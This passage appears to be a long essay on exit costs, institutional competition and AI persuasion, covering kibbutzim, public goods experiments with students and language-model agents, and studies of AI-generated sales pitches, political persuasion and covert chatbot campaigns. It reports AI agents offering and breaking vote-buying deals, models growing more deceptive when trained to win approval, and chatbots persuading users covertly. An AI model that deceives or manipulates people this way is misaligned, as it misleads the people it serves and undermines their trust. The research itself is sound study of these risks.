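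The findings about wealth are also ambiguous, because members who leave a rich kibbutz forfeit more, but it is also a nicer place to live. In the cost model's terms, a swimming pool adds to both service and exit cost. A cleaner test would compare kibbutzim of equal wealth that paid leavers different amounts.

The departures pressured kibbutzim to change, as Tiebout would expect, and the few that reformed early lost fewer members afterwards. But members who could earn well elsewhere gained the most from the reforms. Those with poor prospects outside lost part of the subsidy they had relied on, some of them in retirement after decades of contributing. In a 2005 survey, members of the more equal kibbutzim reported a weaker work ethic but a better social atmosphere, so it is hard to say which arrangement served people better overall.

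### When lock-in becomes a trap

An exit cost that people knowingly accept when they join can make insurance and trust possible. Imposing the same cost later is more dangerous, because members get nothing in return and managers can exploit them. In the example, before the crisis, productive members gain $5,000 a year by staying and less productive ones gain $25,000. Managers could take almost that much from each member before anyone left, so they could take the most from those with the worst alternatives.

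Equal sharing gave some protection to members who could not easily leave. If everyone must receive the same amount, managers cannot take more than $5,000 from anyone without losing the most productive members. When pay varies, managers can treat mobile members well and take more from the rest. Kibbutz leaders also had less chance to exploit anyone because they held office for only a few years.

The Soviet collective farm also pooled land and labour, but the state forced many peasants to join and restricted their movement. Abramitzky points out that such farms did not have to make people want to stay. Kibbutz members had agreed to forfeit their property, but a kibbutz still had to offer productive people more than they could get by leaving with nothing.

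Even kibbutzim made leaving harder in ways that members had not clearly agreed to. For many years they did not allow members to go to college. By the 1970s members could study subjects the kibbutz needed, such as agronomy, but not law, which would have been useful in any city. The kibbutz supported its students, so it had a fair reason to prefer courses that would benefit it, but the restriction also made members less employable elsewhere. Members later pushed for the freedom to study whatever they liked, which suggests that they still had some voice in the rules.

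These restrictions were hardest on people born in a kibbutz, who had never chosen it. Stanford Magazine reports that their ideological zeal was weaker than their parents', and quotes Abramitzky on leaving: "you can take your brain with you, but you can't take your house". They also had nothing to inherit, because their parents owned nothing privately.

People born inside a kibbutz arguably faced much the same choice as the founders, except that their alternative was much worse. They had a right to stay, they met other Israelis during military service, and at twenty they did not yet know how productive they would be. The insurance might have appealed to them as well. But in the example, a founder who stayed out of the kibbutz could expect an average of $55,000 a year, including income from private property, while someone born inside who left could expect only $40,000. Those born inside might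 therefore accept a kibbutz that offered $45,000, which no founder would have joined, so their decision to stay is weaker evidence that it served them well.

A kibbutz could have made this choice fairer by letting young adults take their share of the property if they left by a certain age. In the model, this would not destroy the insurance, because the more productive people would be no more likely to leave than others if they didn't yet know their abilities. In practice, twenty-year-olds have some idea of how well they will do, so the most promising might still leave first, and a kibbutz deep in debt could hardly afford to pay out leavers' shares.

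## Experiments in which people and AI agents choose their rules

Researchers cannot fully tell from kibbutz records which members liked living there and which could not afford to leave. In a laboratory, they can set the cost of leaving. They can also give two groups the same resources but different rules, and watch which group people join. Many such experiments use the public goods game, in which each player decides how much to put into a common pot.

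### One round of the game

Suppose four players have 20 tokens each. Whatever they put into the pot grows by 60 per cent and is then split equally among all four, including any who gave nothing. If all four give everything, the pot grows from 80 to 128 and each player ends with 32, compared with 20 if nobody gives anything.

If three players contribute all their tokens and the fourth contributes none, the pot grows from 60 to 96 and each player receives 24. The three contributors end with 24 tokens each and the free rider with 44. A player gets back only 0.4 of each token they contribute, so they end with more by keeping their tokens, whatever the others do.

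Punishment can change this. Suppose each player can pay 1 token to reduce another player's total by 3. If the three contributors spend 2 tokens each on punishing the free rider, the free rider loses 18 and ends with 26, less than the 32 they would have earned by contributing. The contributors end with 22. Each contributor would have done better to leave the punishing to the other two, so punishment has its own free-rider problem.

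### The students who first avoided punishment

*Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) describes an experiment that Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach published in *Science* in 2006. The players were 84 students at the University of Erfurt, in seven separate populations of 12. In each of 30 rounds, every player chose one of two groups and then played the public goods game with the others who had chosen that group.

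The pot worked as in the example above, and everyone received another 20 tokens each round. In one group, players could spend these extra tokens on punishing or rewarding each other. Each token spent on punishment took 3 tokens from its target, and each token spent on reward gave its target 1. In the other group, players kept the extra tokens. If nobody punished, each player in either group therefore earned 52 tokens a round when everyone cooperated fully and 40 when everyone free rode.

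| | Group with sanctions | Group without |
|---|---|---|
| Share of players, first round | 36.9% | 63.1% |
| Share of players, last round | 92.9% | 7.1% |
| Average contribution, first round | 12.7 | 7.3 |
| Average contribution, last round | 19.4 | 0 |
| Average payoff, first round | 38.1 | 44.4 |
| Average payoff, last round | about 51.5 | 40 |

In the final round, the group with sanctions achieved 95.8 per cent of the possible gains, and the group without them achieved none. The last row follows from these shares.

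In the first round, free riders earned 49.7 in the group without sanctions but only 30.2 in the group with sanctions, where others punished them heavily. In the second round, more players copied the successful free riders. But free riders depend on other people's contributions, and contributions in their group soon collapsed. From the fifth round on, high contributors in the group with sanctions earned more than free riders in the group without them.

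Players then moved to the group with sanctions. About 80 per cent of them raised their contribution as they switched, and 27 per cent went straight from giving nothing to giving everything. Most newcomers also began punishing at once, although they could have earned slightly more by leaving that to others.

The group depended on a minority to get started. About 13 per cent of all players contributed a lot and paid to punish others in the first round. They gave up less as free riding became rare, and in the last ten rounds high contributors who punished earned only 1.3 per cent less than those who did not.

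Gürerk also tested the two kinds of sanction separately. A group that could only punish did as well as one with both, but cooperation faded in a group that could only reward. Players mostly rewarded people who were already contributing, which gave free riders little reason to change.

Competition worked well here because the conditions were close to Tiebout's. After every round, players saw the anonymised contributions and earnings of everyone in both groups, and moving between groups was free. Players could not talk to each other, so nobody could advertise a group. Neither group had a manager who gained from its size, so nobody had a reason to hold people in it. Full cooperation paid each member the same however many people joined, so members, unlike suburban homeowners, had no motive to keep newcomers out.

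Even so, the benefits of the better rules took time to appear. If the experiment had ended after four rounds, free riding in the group without sanctions would have looked like the better choice. Real institutions whose rules leave members worse off at first may lose those members before the benefits arrive.

### The same choice with language models

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, repeated the design with AI agents, in this case seven copies of one language model that each chose their own moves in the game. The agents played 15 rounds with the same tokens and sanctions as the students. They saw anonymised results from both groups, could not communicate, and were not told what to aim for.

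| Model | Chose sanctions | Average contribution | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | over 99% | 18.7 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59% | 14.9 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98% | 14.3 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 13.7 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high setting | 70% | 12.6 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium setting | 100% | 11.1 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low setting | 43% | 9.3 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 48% | 9.2 | 43.5 |
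| o1-mini | 28% | 5.4 | 39.8 |

The five reasoning models in the bottom rows, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem at length before answering, contributed less than the four conventional models. The o1-mini agents' contributions fell to zero over time, and one agent wrote that giving nothing would maximise its own payoff. OpenAI also made GPT-4o, one of the conventional models, so differences between companies alone don't explain the gap.

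These runs date from early 2025, and o1-preview and o3-mini at its high setting were each run only once. The results show that training a model to reason did not automatically make it cooperative, but they don't show how the reasoning models of late 2026 would play.

The conventional models reached the same outcome as the students, but they seem to have done so in a different way. The Llama agents chose a group 525 times over five runs and picked the one with sanctions all but about twice. They must have preferred sanctions from the start, so there was hardly any competition between the two sets of rules. Their training text may have included accounts of the Erfurt experiment. The GPT-4o agents almost never punished anyone and relied on rewards, which had failed to sustain cooperation among the students.

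Joining the group with sanctions also didn't guarantee a good result. The o3-mini agents at the high setting earned less than the 40 tokens they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Their contributions should have brought them about 47.5 tokens. Rewards only move tokens from one player to another, so punishment probably destroyed the difference.

In the Erfurt experiment, people moved because punishment raised contributions. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) found that the option to punish lowered contributions among agents running six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open model family from 2024. The agents played ten rounds in fixed groups of four, with no choice of rules. Their final-round contributions fell by between 0.25 and 2.3 tokens out of 20, whereas in comparable experiments with people, the option to punish raises them by about 12.

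Agents of some model sizes mostly punished the highest contributors. They often did so in the first round, when they had nothing to retaliate for. Teo warns that this pattern was unstable and that the software counted some unreadable answers as decisions not to punish.

Without punishment, human contributions in this game fall by about 0.9 tokens a round, but the Qwen agents' contributions stayed level or rose slightly. So these agents would have had neither of the students' reasons to change groups, because the group without sanctions would not have collapsed and the one with sanctions would not have pulled ahead. A rule that wins among people may therefore not win among agents, though larger and newer models may well respond differently from these.

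### Agents that campaign to run a group

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a manager to the public goods game, whereas neither group in Erfurt had anyone in charge. In the main version, five agents play 20 rounds and elect a manager every five rounds. Only the manager sees what each agent contributed and can punish or reward agents. Before each vote, candidates give speeches and can send private messages to individual voters. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus, most of which now have successors.

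Agents in all-Grok groups contributed something 16 per cent of the time without a manager and every time with one, but the groups with managers could also talk, while the groups without them could not. In a separate test, talking alone raised the rate for Grok to 95 per cent, so the manager may have added little.

Paying the manager changed how agents sought the job. When the job had no salary, only Claude and Qwen offered private deals, such as a reward in return for a vote. A salary of 5 tokens a round more than doubled Qwen's rate and led Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok to offer deals too, though much less often. GPT-4o never offered any. Both sides kept only 18 per cent of the deals that Seyedin and colleagues could trace to the end. Some of this bargaining may still have helped the group, since groups under Claude earned the most.

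Groups rarely voted out their managers. Single-model groups never did so in 27 elections, and mixed groups did so in 4 out of 48. Challengers split the opposing votes, and the incumbent won with the largest share. A group that is doing well has little reason to change its manager, so these results don't prove capture. But the voters also had no neighbouring group to compare theirs with, whereas American voters can compare their governor's taxes with those in neighbouring states. With five trials per setup and no estimate of the variation between them, small differences in these results mean little.

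*LLM Economist* (2025) contains a clearer case of capture. Its agents also vote on who governs them. Candidates publish tax plans each year, and the winner sets the taxes. In a society of three, two workers kept electing each other. The third could vote but had no other society to join, and ended up about 25 per cent worse off. In a society of 100, the leadership changed almost every year.

### Constitutions that evolve to raise a score

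Researchers wrote the competing rules in the experiments above. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) instead produce the rules through a process of selection. Six agents, all copies of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, spend 40 turns on a small grid. They form two teams, which gather wood, stone and gems for building projects. Every ten turns an overseer eliminates the agent that has delivered least. The agents follow a constitution, here a short list of rules in plain English.

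The search starts from hostile rules. A language model revises a constitution, the agents play two games under it, and later revisions build mostly on the versions that scored best. Three populations evolve side by side for 30 rounds and regularly exchange their best constitutions. The process therefore has variation, copying and unequal success, as Lewontin's conditions require. The score is

S = 0.5·P + 0.3·V − 0.2·C

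where P is the share of the building work completed, V is the share of agents that survive and C is the amount of conflict. A negative result counts as zero.

| Constitution | Score | Work completed | Survivors | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile rules: sabotage and hoard | 0 | 26% | 0% | 100% |
| Human-written: be helpful, harmless and honest | 0.249 | 30% | 33% | 0% |
| Written by Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.332 | 51% | 33% | 9% |
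| Evolved | 0.556 | 91% | 33% | 0% |

The winning constitution has seven rules in order of priority. Agents must immediately deliver whatever they are carrying, deliver more than the teammate who has delivered least, and gather more when they have nothing to deliver. They should head for whatever their team lacks most, give surplus to nearby teammates, announce only rich finds, and attack only if attacked. Agents spent 62 per cent of their actions on messages and other social moves under the human-written rules, often announcing plans instead of carrying them out, compared with less than 1 per cent under the evolved rules.

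The comparison somewhat favours the evolutionary search, which could test and revise its rules many times. Claude had only one attempt, and the human-written constitution consists of three general principles not designed for this game. Kumar and colleagues say that Claude knew the objective, but the prompt they print describes the game without mentioning the score.

Evolution was very good at raising the score, and almost all of the difference in score between the evolved and human-written rules comes from productivity. Survival added exactly 0.1 to the score of each of the top three constitutions, because the overseer eliminates four of the six agents whatever the rules are. Apart from conflict, the formula doesn't measure what agents want or how they treat each other. Even the stated reason for the rule against attacks is that "minimizing conflict protects score".

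A follow-up study, *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026), shows the gap between the score and the members' interests more clearly. The researchers evolved rules for a public goods game in which six agents each receive 10 tokens a round and the pot grows by half. Under the winning rules, agents were to contribute all 10 tokens and pay to punish anyone who gave less. The researchers then kept these rules but made the pot shrink by a quarter, so that contributing destroyed value.

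| | Pot grows by half | Pot shrinks by a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Score with no constitution | 0.332 | 0.513 |
| Score with rules the agents voted for | 0.380 | 0.536 |
| Score with evolved rules | 0.470 | 0.477 |
| Tokens per agent if all contribute fully | 15 | 7.5 |

The evolved rules went from best to worst, and an agent in a fully obedient group would earn half as much as before. The rules' own score hardly changed, so a manager who watched only that score would not have noticed a problem. The score in this game seems to reward using the pot, whether or not the agents gain from it.

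The agents that voted on their own rules could see what happened to the pot, and their rules worked better than no rules in both conditions. In 30 runs across three games, they never proposed paying to punish one another, though their rules did include minimum contributions and a 5 per cent penalty for giving too little. Most of the Erfurt students also avoided punishment at first, but unlike the voting agents, they had a rival group to learn from and could see it prosper with punishment.

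A score can also fail to show who benefits. Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, tested four models (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) in the same small market under five sets of trading rules. Trade achieved 66.5 per cent of the possible gains when sellers posted the prices and 66.2 per cent when buyers did, but buyers' share of the gains achieved was 83.7 per cent in the first case and 14.3 per cent in the second. A process that selected rules by total gains would rate these two markets almost equally. If sellers controlled the institution, they could choose the rules that favoured them, under which buyers post the prices, and barely lower its score.

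An AI-governed institution that copies a rival's successful rules may also find that they fail when run on a different model. In *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026) organised teams of agents along the lines of seven historical governments and measured how many tasks they completed. A structure from Tang dynasty China, in which one office reviews another's plans, had the highest success rate with MiniMax M2.5 (88.2 per cent) but the lowest with Gemini 2.5 Flash (27.2 per cent).

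### Adding persuasion and exit fees

None of these experiments lets rival institutions compete for members while charging those who leave, or lets them advertise to each other's members. A search of recent preprints on AI agents found no experiment that does, though the much larger literature on human players may contain one. The parts for such an experiment already exist. The Erfurt design has rival groups and free movement. The game with elected managers has salaries, speeches and private deals, but no way for players to leave, which Seyedin and colleagues note as a limitation.

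A combined experiment could give each group a manager who earns a token per member per round. The manager would divide a fixed budget between making the pot grow faster, sending messages to players in both groups, and raising a fee for anyone who leaves. These uses correspond to service, persuasion and exit cost in the cost model. Researchers would need to test messages and fees separately as well as together, because a fee may most harm people who joined because of a false promise.

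If leaving a group costs 60 tokens, a member who could earn 12 more per round in the other group should pay the fee if more than five rounds remain. A member who could earn only 2 more per round should never pay it in a 30-round game. A moderate fee would therefore do little to keep members in a terrible institution early on, but could keep them in a mediocre one throughout. The experiment should also compare fees that players know about before joining with fees that managers add later, since only the first kind resembles what kibbutz founders accepted.

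Experiments on persuasion could naturally start with honest information. When Gürerk showed new players the results of an earlier experiment, they were less reluctant to join the group that punished, and reached full cooperation sooner. Other versions could let managers choose which results to show, or say whatever they like. Researchers would then have to measure members' earnings separately from how many members a group has and how satisfied they say they are.

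If AI agents take part, each group should include several different current models. When identical agents all prefer the same rules from the first round, as the Llama agents did, competition can't affect which rules they choose. Some members should be people, because a model trained to win over an audience may not persuade people and other models equally well.

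## Language models trained to win sales, votes and attention

An institution that writes its publicity with a language model can train the model on whatever wins people over. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained small models to win customers, votes and likes from simulated audiences, and found that the models often became more deceptive as they became more popular. The models only wrote messages, so the experiment tested persuasion, not how well an institution serves people or how hard it is to leave.

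### Three simulated markets

In the sales task, a model turned an Amazon description of an electronic product into a one-paragraph pitch. In the election task, it turned a congressional candidate's biography into a short speech, and in the social media task, it turned a news article into a post. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. The prompts included an instruction to stay faithful to the source.

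El and Zou used two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, both far smaller than the leading systems. A third model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. As each character, it read two competing messages, wrote down a reaction and chose between them.

The simplest training method was rejection fine-tuning. The model wrote two messages about the same item, the audience voted, and the model learned to imitate the winning message and the reasoning that led to it. Another method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what each audience member wrote about the messages.

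To measure harm, El and Zou had GPT-4o answer a fixed question about each message. For sales pitches, the question was whether the pitch would probably count as an unfair or deceptive practice, in wording taken from American consumer law. For speeches and posts, "disinformation" meant any number or statistic that was not in the source. That definition would include a true figure from elsewhere but exclude an invented anecdote without numbers. In one case, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model's post gave 80. Human annotators checked 100 of GPT-4o's verdicts and agreed with 88.

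### What the headline figures measure

El and Zou's summary reports a 6.3 per cent increase in sales alongside 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing, a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share alongside 22.3 per cent more disinformation, and a 7.5 per cent rise in engagement alongside 188.6 per cent more disinformation. The gains are percentage points above a 50 per cent tie, whereas the harms are relative increases, mostly from low starting points. A 6.3 per cent increase in sales therefore means that the trained model won 56.3 per cent of contests against its untrained version.

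The sales and election pairs also combine results from different training runs. The table lists each gain next to the harm that the same model produced.

| Task | Model and method | Contests won | Harmful messages before | Harmful messages after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% | +5.7% |
| Sales | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
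| Elections | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22.3% |
| Elections | Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Social media | Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |

In the largest increase, the number of posts with unsupported figures rose from about 17 to about 49 out of 1,024. But Llama's posts, which were much less accurate to begin with, became more accurate under the same training.

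The sales result is weaker than it looks, because the whole 14 per cent increase comes from one of the three checks GPT-4o ran on each set of pitches. That check flagged 1.76 per cent of Llama's pitches before training with text feedback and 2.73 per cent after. The other two checks each flagged 2.54 per cent both times.

El and Zou then repeated the tests with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether each person lived in a city. The models' gains were larger on average. Misleading pitches rose again, by an average of 18 per cent, and so did populist language, by 19 per cent. Unsupported numbers in campaign speeches did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Competition for approval made these models less honest in many of the tests, a more modest result than the steady erosion El and Zou describe.

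### Customers who never receive the product

The game ended once the simulated shoppers had chosen between two pitches. They never received the product, so they could not discover that the "silicone" case was plastic. They also could not look anything up, warn anyone else or avoid the seller next time. The experiment therefore leaves out most of what would make honesty profitable.

El and Zou tested one set of pitches on people. Thirty-eight participants compared descriptions of 49 products and preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 per cent. This is very close to the simulated result, so the model had learned something that appeals to people too. Like the simulated customers, the participants never received a product.

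Deception probably explains little of the gain. GPT-4o flagged only 2.6 per cent of the trained model's pitches. If every flagged pitch had won all its contests instead of half, the model's share would have risen by 1.3 points, but it rose by 5.9. The rest presumably came from livelier writing or from exaggerations too mild for GPT-4o to flag.

This also means that shoppers learning from a bad purchase might not do much to stop misleading pitches. Suppose 100 shoppers split 56 to 44 in favour of the trained seller, and no one who was misled comes back. At the rates in the table, the trained seller loses one or two customers and its rival loses one. The trained seller stays well ahead and has no reason to find out which part of its training won it more customers. Repeat customers would matter more if the seller also trained on their later choices, since a pitch that lost a customer would then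 count as a failure. El and Zou suggest training on feedback from real users for much the same reason.

A phone case is also cheap to replace, whereas a family that moves to a new city because of a false claim about its schools has sold a house and can't easily reverse the move.

### Trials with people

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest trial of AI persuasion so far. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, and rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. Averaged across conditions, the conversations moved their ratings by 9.4 points. The researchers estimate that combining the best model, prompt and training would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.1. A month after talking to GPT-4o,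 people retained between 36 and 42 per cent of the change.

Models were most persuasive when they gave a large amount of information. Those told to argue from facts and evidence were 27 per cent more persuasive than those simply told to persuade, and did better than those told to use stories or appeal to a person's moral values. Tailoring the argument to the individual added only about half a point.

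More information also meant more mistakes. With the prompt for facts and evidence, 62 per cent of the claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other prompts. In the combination the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average.

This looks like the pattern in *Moloch's Bargain*, and one part of the trial resembles its training fairly closely. Hackenburg and colleagues had a second model choose the most promising of at least 12 draft replies at every turn. For two open Llama models, this raised persuasiveness by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. However, when they trained the same models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations, which is nearer to rejection fine-tuning, accuracy rose by 4.9 points and persuasiveness hardly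 changed. When they told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. So the false claims seem to be mostly a by-product of making many claims quickly, and an institution could probably drop them without losing much persuasiveness.

The same week, *Nature* published a trial on elections by Hause Lin and colleagues. It covered more than 5,800 people in the United States, Canada and Poland, according to *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, and another 500 who discussed a local ballot measure. A chatbot argued for one candidate over a few rounds of messages. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris moved by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and that about a third of the change remained a month later. Political advertising typically shifts vote choices by less than one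 point. Chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, although the researchers had told every chatbot to stick to facts.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, compared AI models with skilled humans in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The models moved opinions 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, whom the researchers paid to prepare. The models were also more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The advantage over debaters disappeared when the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

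People in these conversations were very poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). But the AI's persuasive effect mostly wore off, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months.

### Chatbots in ordinary use

Participants in all these trials had agreed to hear an argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to what an institution might do with an assistant its members use every day. They built a chatbot with web search, a voice mode and a daily news digest, and 3,160 people spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version that argued against their view of universal basic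 income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

Eight weeks of the hidden campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. Among people who had used the ordinary version, a single open argument at the end moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. In a referendum on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the hidden campaign would have shifted about 1 per cent of votes and the open argument 21 per cent.

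The hidden campaign mostly failed to reach people. Only about 3 per cent of conversations mentioned basic income, and 40 per cent of users never came across it, even after the researchers added economic news to everyone's digest to create more openings. Users whose earlier conversations suggested many openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with few, but were no more persuaded.

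Users also rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did, and said they were less inclined to keep using it, by 0.11 standard deviations. They used it just as much during the study, but Velez and colleagues were paying them to hold ten conversations a week, so the study can't show whether they would have left otherwise. If they would have, covert persuasion drives away some of the members it is meant to keep, an effect the cost model leaves out.

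### Persuading people about a service they use

Most people learn about basic income, immigration and presidential candidates from others, but a member who visits a clinic every month can also judge it from experience. None of these trials tried to convince people that a service they used was better than it was, so the effects they found may not carry over to institutions that members deal with daily.

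There are hints that people are harder to persuade about subjects they know well. The shift was only 2 or 3 points for Trump and Harris, whom American voters had already heard a lot about, but Lin and colleagues found double-digit shifts on the Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Fewer voters probably had a settled opinion on the measure, though the two questions differ in other ways.

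Suppose a new member hears that the clinic deserves 9 out of 10 and gives this claim as much weight as five visits of their own. Every visit turns out to be worth 4. The member's estimate is then

(5 × 9 + n × 4) / (5 + n)

after n visits. It starts at 9, falls to 6.5 after five visits and reaches 5 after twenty. In the terms of the cost model, d falls from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.2, with no AI adviser involved.

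Experience can't do this for everything. Most people rarely need a court, and they find out whether a pension is sound when it is too late to choose another. Someone who waits three hours at the clinic may not know whether the managers or a flu epidemic caused the delay. Above all, members experience their own institution and not its rivals. Managers who could no longer convince members that their clinic was good might still convince them that the clinic in the next town was worse, a claim as far from members' own experience as any in the trials.

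Newcomers are easier to persuade than established members for the same reason. Persuasion could therefore bring in newcomers, whom lock-in cannot attract, and lock-in could then keep them once they learn what the service is like.

### Rulers who can buy a majority

The trials measure how a conversation affects one person. In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) asks what rulers would do over time if they still needed a majority but AI let them change public opinion cheaply.

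In the model, an elite governs a public that chooses between two policies. A share p of the public supports policy 1 and the rest support policy 0. In each period, events determine which policy the elite wants, and it wants policy 1 with probability π. The elite can then pay to change p before the majority decides. If opinion is exactly split, the elite chooses. The elite gains H if it gets the policy it wants. The cost of shifting opinion is convex, so each further percentage point costs more than the one before.

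Suppose winning one decision is worth H = 4 to the elite, and a shift of x percentage points costs c(x) = (x/10)². A shift of 10 points then costs 1, 20 points costs 4 and 30 points costs 9, so the elite would never pay for more than 20 points to win one decision. Kunievsky calls this limit Δ and defines it by c(Δ) = H.

Suppose there are two periods, which the elite values equally, and it is equally likely to want either policy tomorrow. Today it wants policy 1, which 60 per cent of people already support. If it does nothing today, its payoff is 4. Tomorrow it gets another 4 if it still wants policy 1, or 3 if it wants the other policy and has to pay for a 10-point shift in public support, so its expected total is 7.5.

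The elite can do slightly better by lowering support for its own policy to about 56.7 per cent. This keeps the majority and subtracts 0.11 from the elite's total today. If the elite changes its mind tomorrow, tipping the majority will subtract 0.44 instead of 1. Its expected total rises to 7.67. The elite therefore gains by turning some people against the policy it is carrying out, because it may soon need them on the other side. Kunievsky proves that a single elite never moves opinion away from an even split, however many periods there are.

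Cheaper persuasion strengthens this pull. At the costs above, an elite with 75 per cent support leaves opinion alone, because reversing such a large majority would cost more than it is worth. If AI cuts the cost to a quarter of that level, the same elite lowers support to about 67 per cent.

The result changes when two elites take turns. Elite A governs today and elite B tomorrow, and in each period they want opposite policies. Today A wants policy 1, which again starts with 60 per cent support.

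| Support for policy 1 after A's move | A's payoff today | A's expected payoff tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 60% (no change) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 70% | 3 | 2 | 5 |

At 50 or 60 per cent, B can get whatever it wants tomorrow at a cost of at most 1. At 70 per cent, this would cost B 4, the same as it would gain, and by assumption B doesn't act when the two are equal. A then gets its way tomorrow whenever it still wants policy 1, which is half the time. Kunievsky calls such a point a semi-lock. There is another at 30 per cent, but it is too far away to be worth reaching here.

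In this example, lowering the cost of persuasion removes the lock. At a quarter of the cost, A would need a majority of 90 per cent to deter B from reversing it. Reaching that majority would cost A 2.25 and gain it only 2, so A stays at 60 per cent and B reverses the majority if it needs to. In Kunievsky's simulations of a long contest, high costs can keep opinion firmly on one side, while low costs move it towards an even split because neither elite can hold a majority against the other.

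Either pattern can occur without capture, because the model doesn't specify why the elite wants a policy. A benevolent government that expected to change its mind would behave the same way. But elections constrain rulers only if public opinion is hard to change, and in the model AI makes it easy to change.

### What happens if citizens can leave

In Kunievsky's model, citizens never move away and learn nothing from living under a policy. They keep whatever opinion the last ruler left them with. Only the elite in power can campaign, so the opposition has to wait until it takes power.

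Exit would interfere with the strategy of splitting opinion evenly. Suppose an elite has brought support down to 57 per cent in a community of 1,000, and a fifth of the 430 opponents leave because they dislike losing. Support among the remaining 914 is then back above 62 per cent, and the elite has lost 86 taxpayers and the flexibility it had worked to gain. A ruler whose income depends on membership would have some reason to keep people closer to agreeing, or to choose policies that fewer of them dislike.

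Exit can also help a ruler who wants to lock in a majority. In the example with two elites, A paid to raise support from 60 to 70 per cent. In a community of 1,000, A could reach the same figure without persuading anyone if 143 of the 400 opponents left. A might make life unpleasant for them, or simply not try to keep them. This is Hirschman's problem of the critics leaving first, except that here the ruler wants them gone. B would then inherit a public it could not afford to win over. Exit restrains such a ruler only if it loses more from the departure of 143 members than it gains from the larger majority.

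### Critics with the same tools

However, critics and rival institutions can also use AI to persuade people cheaply. In the *Science* trial, a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop was as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o when a second model chose its replies. A residents' association could afford such a system. Critics who rely on people alone would be at a disadvantage, judging by how the debaters did.

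Vargiu and Nai point out that real politics is full of contrasting messages, whereas the chatbots in the trials argued for one side. Equal persuasion from both sides might cancel out and leave members to judge by the service, but the service would not necessarily improve. If two cities both move money from their clinics to their campaigns, neither gains residents and both have worse clinics. Critics do more good than rival advertisers because they can make false claims less believable instead of adding competing ones.

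Equal access is not certain either. Hackenburg and colleagues note that companies that build the models could influence a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Something like this already happens, for defensible reasons. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on campaign speeches, OpenAI's system rejected the job as unsafe, though it accepted the sales and social media tasks. An institution that supplies its members' only AI assistant could likewise prevent it from arguing for its critics' positions.

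AI can also check claims fairly well. For the *Science* trial, a model with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and on a sample its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. No residents' association could pay people to check that many claims. Persuasive AI can correct beliefs as well as distort them. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average, a larger effect than that of their own open argument about basic income.

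A fact-checker would leave most of the persuasion in place. Persuasion depended on the number of claims, and false claims worked no better than true ones. A city could therefore describe its three good schools at length, never mention the other nine, and pass every check. Members would need an adviser that looks for what the city has left out and compares the city with others, which is harder than rating a sentence as true or false.

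The adviser also has to see what members are told. Velez and colleagues argue that outsiders could detect covert persuasion by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers change. This is easy with a public chatbot. But if an institution sends each member different messages through a private account, outsiders can compare them only if the institution opens its records or enough members share theirs.

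## A proof that rival AI providers can serve a user

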